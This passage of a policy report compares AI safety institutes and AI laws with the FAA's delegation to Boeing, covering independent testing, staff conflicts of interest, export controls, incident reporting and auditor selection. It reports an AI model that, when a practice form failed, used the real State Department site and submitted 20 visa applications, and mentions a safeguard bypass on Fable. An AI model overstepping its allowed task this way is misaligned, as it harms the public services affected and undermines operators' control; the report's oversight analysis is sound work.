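In one respect this arrangement is better than the one at Boeing, because AISI has not officially endorsed evidence it couldn't check. An airline passenger in 2018 could reasonably think the government had found the 737 MAX safe, but nobody should think the government has found Astra safe. The arrangement also demands less of developers. As with GPT-5.5, OpenAI did not have to wait for AISI to finish testing, and it released Astra with a note that the monitoring tests were incomplete.

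### How to find out what an institute can verify alone

An institute could measure much of this by picking ten of a developer's published tests at random after a release, running them on the released model with its own staff, and publishing both sets of scores. If the scores agreed as closely as the two virology scores for Astra, governments could accept most of a developer's routine results after checking a sample, and spend their own time on new questions. The tests the institute could not repeat, such as those built from employees' coding sessions, would be just as informative, because they would show what it has to take on trust.

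To measure how much company-supplied context matters, an institute could write down its conclusions about a model before seeing that context, then read the developer's logs, training details and internal results, and record how its conclusions changed. If they changed little across several models, the worry about depending on developers for facts would be exaggerated. If the institute often had to withdraw a conclusion, a lack of context would be a serious weakness that better laboratories would not fix.

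In the hardest trial, a developer could train a known flaw into some copies of a model and give AISI a mixture of flawed and ordinary copies without saying which was which. AISI would test them first with only the access a customer has, and then with progressively more. The level at which it began to find the flaws reliably would show how much access it needs. Ministers could then decide what to ask of developers on a far better basis than either side's general claims about trust.

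## Staff who move between developers and institutes

An AI institute could become as short of expertise as the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, because many of the people who know how to test advanced models work for the companies that build them. An institute can hire these people or borrow them, but each option creates a different conflict of interest, and one is more serious than the other.

### Four ways to use a company's expert

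Suppose an engineer at OpenAI is very good at breaking a model's safeguards, and the British government wants her help.

If AISI hired an OpenAI employee, she would resign from OpenAI, and AISI would pay her and direct her work. She might still be lenient when testing OpenAI's models, either because she owns OpenAI shares that a bad result could make less valuable or because she feels loyal to former colleagues. She could sell the shares, and old loyalties usually weaken with time.

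OpenAI could second her to AISI instead. Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, defines a secondment as a temporary assignment in which the person remains employed by the home organisation. If OpenAI kept paying her salary, she would be testing her own employer's products. Even if the government covered her salary, she would expect to return to OpenAI, where the people deciding her next promotion would care about what she had found.

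A tester could work at AISI for a few years and then leave for OpenAI. The conflict of interest starts before she leaves, since a tester who hopes for a job at OpenAI has a reason not to annoy the company. Once she has left, OpenAI employs someone who knows how AISI chooses its tests.

An ODA unit member makes findings for the government while employed by the company. This is the most direct conflict of interest, because a manager who wants the aircraft approved may also influence the member's pay and career. Nobody at AISI or CAISI has an equivalent job.

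OpenAI could recall an employee seconded to AISI, but it could get a former employee back only by persuading her to leave AISI. Hiring therefore creates less dependence than any other way of getting a developer's expertise.

### AISI's recruits

More staff have moved from developers to the AI Security Institute (AISI) than the other way. AISI once reported having over 30 technical staff, including senior people who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and by mid-2026 it had more than 100. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. She became AISI's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of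 Oxford.

Other leaders came from elsewhere. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute from its beginnings as a government taskforce, is a technology investor. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported.

These names are weak evidence about the backgrounds of the people who run most of the tests. The AI Security Institute describes its technical staff as having experience from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", which could be true whether ten or sixty of them had worked for developers.

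Staff who join an institute from a developer may review or assist their old employer's work. The AI Security Institute's 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, was for a team that studies whether tests and monitoring of advanced models can be trusted. The work could include reviewing a developer's safety case (its argument that a model is safe enough) before the developer decides whether to deploy the model. Staff also help developers' safety teams improve their methods. AISI told applicants that their colleagues would include alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, so a former Anthropic employee could plausibly review Anthropic's safety case.

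To attract such people, AISI sets pay outside the civil service's usual framework for digital specialists. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. At the highest level, a technical allowance of £73,475 more than doubles the base salary of £71,525.

### What AISI publishes about conflicts

The most detailed public rules concern Hogarth. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out what he agreed with the department's most senior official when he took the job in June 2023. He would hold no investments directly related to the institute's work, so he sold his shares in three AI companies: Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. The sale price was based on the shares' value on his appointment, so he would not profit from any later rise. He kept a stake in a fourth, Stability AI, but arranged to make no personal gain from it.

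Hogarth also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share non-public information with his outside interests. He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural but recused himself from its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. These rules are much stricter than any an ODA could impose, because its members can hardly recuse themselves from matters that affect their own employer.

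But they applied to one person. DSIT's registers of interests (2024) cover board members, committee members and people whom ministers appoint directly, which normally leaves out ordinary AISI researchers. The 2026 advertisement refers applicants to security vetting and the Civil Service Code, but has no rule on owning shares in a developer or testing a former employer's models.

AISI may well have such rules internally. A freedom of information request for the declarations of Matt Clifford, a government AI adviser with a role at AISI, quoted an earlier assurance from DSIT that he had declared all relevant conflicts to its permanent secretary. Outsiders can't judge declarations they can't read, and AISI could publish more without waiting for a new law. Sovereign AI, another British government unit, did so in *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026),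 which concerns a civil servant whom ministers had no part in choosing. Private evaluators have started too. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes that organisation's policy.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to its government page, so DSIT's registers are no longer the obvious place to look for its staff.

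### Leaving for a developer

Britain's Business Appointment Rules restrict what civil servants may do for up to two years after they leave. Typical conditions bar them from lobbying the government for a new employer or using privileged information from their old job. These conditions deal with lobbying better than with testing, because a former AISI tester could help a developer prepare for AISI's next evaluation without ever contacting a minister, and it would be hard to tell whether she was using her general skill or what she remembered of AISI's methods.

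Paul Christiano, who led AI safety work at the American institute, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. Rishi Sunak, who created AISI, has since taken roles at Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Financial News (2026) reported suspicions that AI companies were recruiting officials to influence regulation.

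Clifford's own case caused the most trouble. He took a global lobbying job at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether some conflicts are too big for recusal to manage. Her question is a good one, because an Anthropic employee chairing ARIA would have to recuse himself from much of the job. Clifford then resigned as chair.

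An institute would worry most about an ordinary tester leaving for a company whose model he had just examined, and none of these three moves was of that kind. Irving's departure counts slightly against the idea that people use AISI as a route to jobs at developers. In *Reflections on AISI* he explains that he left DeepMind to join the institute and is now leaving for family reasons, to start a nonprofit research organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area.

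### Collin Burns

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He had reportedly given up his Anthropic equity. The department replaced him within days.

The published accounts differ. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the Commerce Department picked someone else. A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

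Anthropic was then in a public fight with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared the company a supply chain risk.

Burns had a conflict of interest, because as director he would have overseen tests of models from two former employers. Giving up equity removes the financial motive, but not friendships or habits of thought. A junior tester can avoid one company's models, but a director who recused himself from everything involving OpenAI and Anthropic would miss a large part of CAISI's work. A careful government might have chosen somebody else for the job.

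It would normally have decided this before choosing him, though, since his past employers were the reason he was qualified. If the Post's account is right, the timing fits the quarrel with Anthropic better than a worry about lenient testing. This is an inference, which the official explanation neither confirms nor contradicts.

CAISI did not get stable leadership in exchange. The Commerce Department's new choice, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent successor within weeks. ABC News reported that it still had not done so by November.

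The case is evidence against the idea that developers are taking over CAISI's staffing. The centre lost a director because of his connection to a developer, or at least soon after officials noticed it. But qualified candidates may now turn down the job if they fear that having worked at an unpopular company will end their appointment. CAISI would then have less expertise of its own and rely more on what developers tell it.

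Barring everyone who has worked for a developer would limit company influence but worsen the shortage of expertise. Published rules that applied equally to every developer would work better. They could require a new director to sell all shares in AI companies and hand decisions about former employers to a deputy for two years. Officials would then find it harder to present a political objection as a conflict of interest.

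### Secondments are hard to find

If developers lent employees to the institutes, the arrangement would be much more like an ODA. AISI's job advertisements leave this possibility open. When it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it advertised a post for 12 to 24 months on loan or secondment, and in its 2026 advertisement it notes that benefits may differ for people who join by secondment.

But there is little sign of developers using the opportunity. DSIT's fellowship scheme brings outside experts into the department part-time for a year and reimburses their employers up to civil service pay levels. Its 2026 brochure profiles three earlier fellows, from University College London, the defence company QinetiQ and the University of Plymouth. Asiya Khan, the fellow from Plymouth, moved to AISI during her placement and worked on ways to measure harms from AI.

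A developer's employee might be able to join the scheme, since one route is through techUK, the tech industry's trade body. The placements for 2026 include a fellow on advanced AI in the Government Office for Science, who would advise on AI capabilities and support policy work that AISI leads. The brochure also says secondees will bring their employers "regulatory understanding" and contacts across the civil service. These benefits are worth much more to a company that may soon face regulation than to a university.

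The funding of a fellowship can also create a conflict of interest. C2D3's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* invited employees of British organisations to work at DSIT, with up to £85,000 a year of their salary reimbursed. If a developer pays for a scheme like this, it may gain goodwill in the department without sending any of its own staff. A public list of fellows would therefore need to name the funder as well as the employer.

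AISI and CAISI have hired former developer employees, who have given up their company salaries, but there is no public evidence that developers have lent the institutes staff. The claim that secondments make the institutes resemble an ODA therefore relies on these hires, although developers may have lent people without announcing it.

### Whether insiders make an institute less dependent

Hiring from developers arguably makes an institute less dependent on them. Somebody who had recently worked on Boeing's flight controls might have known which coordination sheets the FAA should request. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer may know which internal tests the company usually runs before a launch, and notice when a summary leaves one out. She also needs less explained to her, so the institute can spend its few days with a model on testing.

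A recruit's knowledge of her former employer gets old quickly. Irving joined AISI from DeepMind at the end of 2023, and much of what he knew then about the company's methods must since have gone out of date. An institute that wants current knowledge has to keep recruiting, and developers can make this difficult by raising salaries. A recruit may also owe her former employer confidentiality, in which case she can use her judgment but can't share what she learned there.

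Expertise also cannot replace access. AISI could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 because the version it received was faulty, and a team of former OpenAI engineers given the same version could not have verified them either.

A subtler worry is that people from the same few companies have the same assumptions about which risks matter. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and rules about owning shares in developers wouldn't prevent it. AISI's mix of academics, intelligence officials and former employees of developers gives some protection, though how much depends on who designs the tests.

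Hiring staff from developers probably makes an institute less dependent on them for skills but does little to reduce its dependence on them for models and facts. It also creates conflicts of interest, but these are easier to manage than having nobody who understands the technology.

### The staffing records to publish

The institutes could publish how many technical staff joined from each developer each year and how many left to join one. The most useful figure would be the number who joined a developer within a year of testing its models. If that number was close to zero, critics could stop worrying about the revolving door at AISI. If such moves made up a large share of all departures, a waiting period before them would be easy to justify.

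AISI already publishes its pay bands, but comparing them with the highest salaries at developers would exaggerate the gap, since not everyone at AISI could get such a salary. It would be better to record what other employers offered to candidates who turned AISI down and to staff who left. Ministers could then see how much more they would have to pay to keep people.

Each test report could state, without naming anyone, how many of the people involved had worked for the developer in the past two years, how many still held its shares, and how many colleagues had recused themselves.

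An institute could also measure bias directly. It could ask former employees of several developers, and colleagues with no such ties, to grade how serious the problems are in the same records of those developers' models' behaviour. If former OpenAI staff graded OpenAI's models more leniently than their colleagues did, but were no more lenient about other developers' models, the institute should keep them off tests of OpenAI's models.

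## What governments can compel or block, and how that has changed

Even an institute staffed by former OpenAI engineers would need OpenAI's permission to test one of its unreleased models, unless a law gave some public body the right to test it. Neither Britain nor the United States had such a law when they announced their institutes in November 2023. The table shows what has changed since, covering powers aimed specifically at advanced AI models and general powers that a government has already used on one.

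| Jurisdiction and date | Demand access to a model? | Demand information? | Block a release? | Impose a fine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government, October 2023 to January 2025 | No | Yes, about the largest models | Not tried | Only under general laws |
| US federal government, December 2026 | No | No general duty | Yes in practice, through export controls | Only under general laws |
| European Union, end of 2023 | No | No | No | No |
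| European Union, since 2 August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not in advance, but it can restrict or withdraw a model | Yes, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| United Kingdom, 2023 to December 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| California, December 2026 | No | Yes, including some incidents | No, but proposed | Yes, up to $1 million per violation |
| Australia, December 2026 | Under consideration | Under consideration | No | Under consideration |

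The last two rows may soon change. On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for compulsory independent testing and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Australia's prime minister has promised an AI safety regulator, and his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed the Medicare breach. But on incident reporting, the government has agreed only to consider a legal duty, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

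### An American review that developers may decline

The US government at first lost some of the right to information about advanced models that it had when its AI institute was new. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

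On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created a review of models' hacking skills. Officials build a classified set of tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may then let the government examine it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

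Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be taking part. The order also states that nothing in the section makes a licence or approval compulsory for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme could miss dangers if major developers decline to join, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short.

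Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers can't opt out of the NSA's oversight, because Trump ordered the agency to build the benchmark. This is true of models that anyone can buy, which the NSA can test without asking. But the order gives the NSA no right to unreleased models, so it depends on developers' consent for early access, as CAISI does.

CAISI has a small part in the scheme. Officials must consult its parent body, NIST, among other agencies when they design the review, but the order does not name NIST among those the NSA's director consults before designating a model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) draws attention to the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with no outsider to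 catch its errors. The FAA also writes and applies its own standards, but it publishes them, so a manufacturer or a court can check whether it applied them correctly.

Nobody outside the process can check the NSA in this way. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials had finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August, but they did not publish it. It was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or say who had taken part. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". A month later, the Federation of American Scientists could still find no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for trusted partners. The framework still seems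 to be unpublished.

Congress gave the Commerce Department power to license pilots and certify aircraft in 1926, and the department published its rules, even though aeroplanes would take decades of regulation and engineering to become safe. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, but this history counts against its argument. The article plays down the secrecy, arguing that officials have little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

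Some secrecy makes sense, since publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it and might help hackers too. But the government could publish the threshold and keep the test secret. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules did this for decades by stating the encryption key length that triggered a review, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. Without a published threshold, a developer can't predict how the government will treat its next model, and outsiders can't tell whether the government treats developers alike.

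### Eighteen days in June

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing scheme, his Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence. The department was using an older law on exports. This did not legally contradict the order, because the disclaimer limits only what its own section authorises.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, used an "is informed" letter, which can tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular product. The bureau had sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The letter of 12 June covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the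 step unprecedented, because the government had not previously controlled AI models or access to them in this way.

The letter did not mention American customers. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone, so the export rule also took both models off the American market.

Anthropic gave its account the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not specify the security concern. Officials had told the company, only verbally, about a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic claimed that other models on the market, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of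 hours in total attacking the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the evidence sound weak, and the government may have known things it could not share. But even if the government had good reasons, the process was poor. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026). In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Sen. Schiff's office, senators accept that the security concerns may have been real but object to opaque and unpredictable standards. Anthropic and the government negotiated in private. Some trusted partners got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

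The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, later than most other regulators, but it gave its reason in a public order that Boeing, the airlines and foreign regulators could all examine. The agency cited new evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking suggesting that the two crashes were alike. Nobody could examine the reason for suspending Fable 5, so nobody could learn from it what would make a model safe enough.

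The episode also affected OpenAI, which had received no letter. On 26 June it limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration, and DW reported that officials had asked it to supply only vetted partners. The government had just shut down a competitor's best models for two weeks, which would make any company attentive to a request. HSF Kramer asked how voluntary the review under Executive Order 14409 could be after this. The review is entirely voluntary in law, but a developer that refuses has to consider what the Commerce Department might do next.

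The government therefore turned out to have a little-known power to stop releases. Officials can use it to take a model away from customers, but it gives them no right to examine the model. An export letter can't compel a developer to hand over its test results, its training records or a copy of the model with the safeguards off.

There is also reason to doubt that safety testing guided the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* discusses the export controls alongside the Pentagon's measures against the company, which followed a months-long dispute. This does not prove that the June letter was a punishment, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

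### Reports that are mandatory in name

In October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's public website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form. The department processed none of the applications. One was from May and the rest were from August, so the government learned of them at least five weeks after the model submitted them, and only because Anthropic reported them.

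Trump had just created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force meant to advise him on how to oversee the technology. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it; Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The task force responded to the visa forms by calling prompt notification a national security obligation for every AI company. But it named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

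About a week later, Clayton cited the same case as a reason the force was considering mandatory reporting, MeriTalk (2026) reported. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, states that no federal law or rule requires developers to report safety incidents, that bills to require it have stalled in Congress, and that the force is not a regulator.

Clayton has said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. These agencies could act against a developer that lied to its customers or broke computer-crime law. It is much less clear that either could punish a developer merely for not disclosing an incident that harmed nobody.

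*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock. Its recommendations are due around mid-February 2027. Michael is designing the system through which developers would warn the government of breaches and other problems. In November he reported progress on national standards for these reports, and in December the task force agreed with the companies that had signed the White House Accord on dates for putting its auditors and internal controls in place. Neither meeting produced a binding rule, and the White House's account of the first one mentions no discussion of new laws.

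A reporting law would help only if it covered the right incidents. California has one, but its officials decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. If attacks like that don't count, officials could read every required report and still miss most of the incidents in 2026.

On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The visa forms and the Hugging Face attack would probably both qualify. If Michael's system adopts the definition, CAISI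 will have helped shape what developers must report, even though it has no power to make them report it.

### Brussels can demand a model

The European Commission could not use its AI Act powers over general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties began.

Under Article 91, the Commission may demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model through an ordinary software interface or deeper technical means, including the source code. The request for access must state its purpose and set a deadline. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about a Union-wide risk, the Commission may tell the developer to reduce the risk, and under Article 93 it may also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A developer that refuses access, ignores such a measure or gives incomplete or misleading answers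 can face the fine shown in the table.

The AI Office's power to evaluate models is narrower than the FAA's right to inspect at any time and for any reason. It may evaluate a model only if the documents were not enough to judge whether the developer was obeying the Act, or if it is investigating a risk to the whole Union, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It must also consult a board of the member states first. The Office will therefore have trouble starting an evaluation if it doesn't already suspect a problem.

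The law also does not delay a model's launch, and an evaluation may take longer than the few months before its developer has a better one. If a developer keeps a model out of Europe, the Commission has little to regulate.

There is little public evidence that the Commission has used its new powers. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to GovAI, which is more than it had to do in California. But the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation after such a report. The office does not appear to have announced a fine or an evaluation under Article 92. Four months is a short time for a new regulator with about 40 people in its safety unit, so the lack of announcements doesn't yet show that the powers are useless.

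### London still has to ask

Britain's row in the table is the same in 2026 as in 2023. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by February 2025 the government was reported to have delayed its plans. It has since refused to rule out legislation, but that does not commit it to introducing any.

Parliament has pressed harder, and the Commons business committee lists the lack of statutory access to models as a gap in British policy. But in November the prime minister was still asking companies to be more open, because no statute let him require it.

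AISI has gained money, staff and a place in the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister, but none of these gives it a right to access a developer's model.

A statute could give AISI that right directly or, as the Ada Lovelace Institute prefers, give it to a separate regulator. If AISI could punish developers, they might tell its testers less. If a separate regulator held the powers, AISI could stay on friendly terms with developers, but the regulator would need its own experts or have to rely on AISI's. Either arrangement would establish who must cooperate with whom, whereas cooperation now depends on how much each developer values the relationship.

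### Where the new power has gone

Much of this supports the view that governments are gaining power over developers. The Commission can now demand a model, the Commerce Department has shut two down, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 after a conversation with officials. None of this would have been likely in 2023, when the American government's main tool was a reporting requirement. But much of the new American power rests on pressure, which a president who dislikes regulation can stop applying at any time.

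Others think security agencies and ministries are gaining power while the technical institutes stay as dependent on developers as before. American events fit this view better. The NSA decides which models the review covers. The export-control office acted on Fable 5 without consulting other agencies. Intelligence and defence officials hold two of the four top posts on the Super Intelligence Force, and the Office of the National Cyber Director made the request that kept new models from AISI in September. CAISI still tests models and writes voluntary guidance, and it is reportedly losing senior staff to the White House.

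The NSA may judge a model's hacking skills better than CAISI could, because it employs experienced hackers and knows about threats it can't disclose. But its review covers only hacking, so it might not catch a model that helped an amateur make a biological weapon or sabotaged safety research. The NSA is also far less likely than AISI to publish an unwelcome result, so customers and legislators would know less about the models even if officials knew more.

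According to Delo, China's government has wide authority over technology companies and has sent officials into AI laboratories to discuss limits on releases. But some of its agencies lack technical skill, and many of the best experts work in private research institutes that have no right to see the companies' most advanced models.

The two accounts are compatible because they describe different places. Europe has given new legal powers to the body that also employs the testers. The United States has used existing powers in new ways and mostly left its testers out. Britain has done neither. "Drift toward aviation-style dependence" poorly describes the American case. The FAA had powers of inspection and let manufacturers do much of the work, whereas the US government has found a way to block models before acquiring any right to inspect them.

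The EU's AI Office is much closer to the FAA's position than any body in London or Washington. It has a small staff, relies heavily on what developers submit, and now has a power that could shut a developer out of the European market. That power gives developers a reason to make the office more accommodating, a reason that hardly existed before August 2026.

Two events in 2027 could change this assessment. If the Super Intelligence Force recommends a reporting law with penalties, and the reports go to CAISI as well as the Pentagon, the American institute will have a source of facts that no developer can withdraw. If the recommendations rely on pressure alone, the argument that the institutes are being bypassed will look stronger. The second event would be a developer resisting a request under Article 92 in Europe for the first time. The Commission could publish when it requested access, when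 it got access and which version it received, and anyone could compare this with what AISI obtained through voluntary requests.

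## Who should choose the evaluators

A law can require a developer to accept an outside evaluation but still let the developer choose the evaluator. Aircraft makers had a similar choice for years, because the ODA scheme let them largely select their own unit members. In December 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress gave the FAA a veto over each appointment. Most arrangements that governments have enacted for AI give them less control than this veto gives the FAA.

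### The FAA's veto over unit members

The rule, section 44741 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, covers anyone selected since 1 January 2022 by a company that designs aircraft, engines, propellers or onboard equipment. According to govinfo's *Title 49—Transportation*, none of these people may join an ODA unit until the FAA approves them. The company applies on the candidate's behalf with evidence of their qualifications, and the FAA has 30 days to decide.

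The FAA also sets the minimum qualifications. It has to consider what it asks of its own employees in similar jobs, and whether a candidate:

- is technically proficient at the delegated work;
- knows the relevant regulations and the principles of safe design or production;
- is of good moral character, with no recent record of serious enforcement action by the FAA;
- can pass any tests or training the FAA thinks necessary.

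The FAA may withdraw its approval of a member at any time and for any reason it considers appropriate. The member can appeal to the FAA but not to a court. A company may propose a rejected candidate again only after the FAA is satisfied that the earlier problem has been dealt with. The law also forbids the FAA to let a company approve its own candidates.

The company still has a lot of control. The FAA can turn people down but can't propose anyone, and every member must be the company's employee, contractor or consultant, or work for one of its suppliers. The FAA may also let a new member work for up to 30 days while it considers the application. If it rejects the person, it has to review each decision they made in the meantime.

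The law also gave the FAA 18 months to review everyone already serving in the units at companies that make large airliners. For a unit of about 1,500 people, the size of Boeing's at the time of the House inquiry, that is more than 80 reviews a month. Congress authorised $3 million a year for the whole scheme. At that pace, the FAA could probably check a person's training and record, but not whether they would stand up to a manager.

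Little is publicly known about how well the veto has worked. The FAA must brief two congressional committees on how quickly it decides, why it rejects people and whether it has enough staff. In 2024, Congress reduced these briefings from one every 90 days to two a year, but extended the requirement to September 2028. The law does not require the FAA to publish what it tells the committees. Even a published approval rate would be hard to interpret, because a rate near 100 percent could mean that companies had become more careful about whom they nominated or that the FAA approved almost anyone.

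The veto might not have made much difference to the MAX, because the unit members who knew about the ten-second simulator result stayed silent, and nothing suggests they lacked the qualifications the law now requires. The FAA's power to withdraw approval could have helped more, because it gives members a reason to care about the FAA's opinion as well as their manager's. But the FAA can use that power only if it finds out what a member has done.

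### From company-chosen to government-appointed

The table orders the AI arrangements roughly by how much say a government has in choosing the evaluators, and includes the aviation rule for comparison.

| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator? | Who pays? | What can the government do about the choice? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Developer | Developer | Nothing announced | Auditors due by the end of 2026 |
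| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Fine a developer that has no proper audit | Audits start in 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Whoever commissions the audit | Usually the company audited | Remove an auditor from a register | Register opens by 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants one | Developer may pay | Designate qualified organisations | Criteria due by 2028 |
| Aviation, section 44741 | Company nominates | Company | Reject or remove any individual | In force since 2022 |
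| Federally funded research centres | US Defense Department | US government | Make the choice itself | Proposal |
| EU independent experts | European Commission | European Commission | Make the choice itself | Power available since August 2026 |

The White House Accord is a one-page voluntary agreement that President Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it has four layers: internal controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of each company's board that hears from the team and the auditor. Trump called the standards "morally binding", CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

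The Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) reported the timetable on 4 December, after the companies met government representatives. The companies promised to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026. The committees are to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether the companies are keeping to the agreement. A company without an auditor on 4 December therefore had less than four weeks to find one, and would probably choose a firm it already knew.

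So far, the government has announced no role for itself in choosing these auditors. In early October, nothing the White House had released gave its Super Intelligence Force a role in enforcing the agreement, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* A week later, Scott Kupor, one of the force's leaders, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). This arrangement would be an improvement, but the timetable iDNES.cz reported does not include it.

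Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary by the law firm Skadden. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state.

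Levi and colleagues describe no step at which Illinois approves the auditor. The state's attorney general could presumably object to an unqualified auditor afterwards, since a developer that fails to get the required audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that must get an audit.

The audit also covers only whether the developer has complied with the Act, not whether its model is dangerous. The Act mainly requires the developer to write, publish and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, so a developer that carefully follows a weak plan could get a good report.

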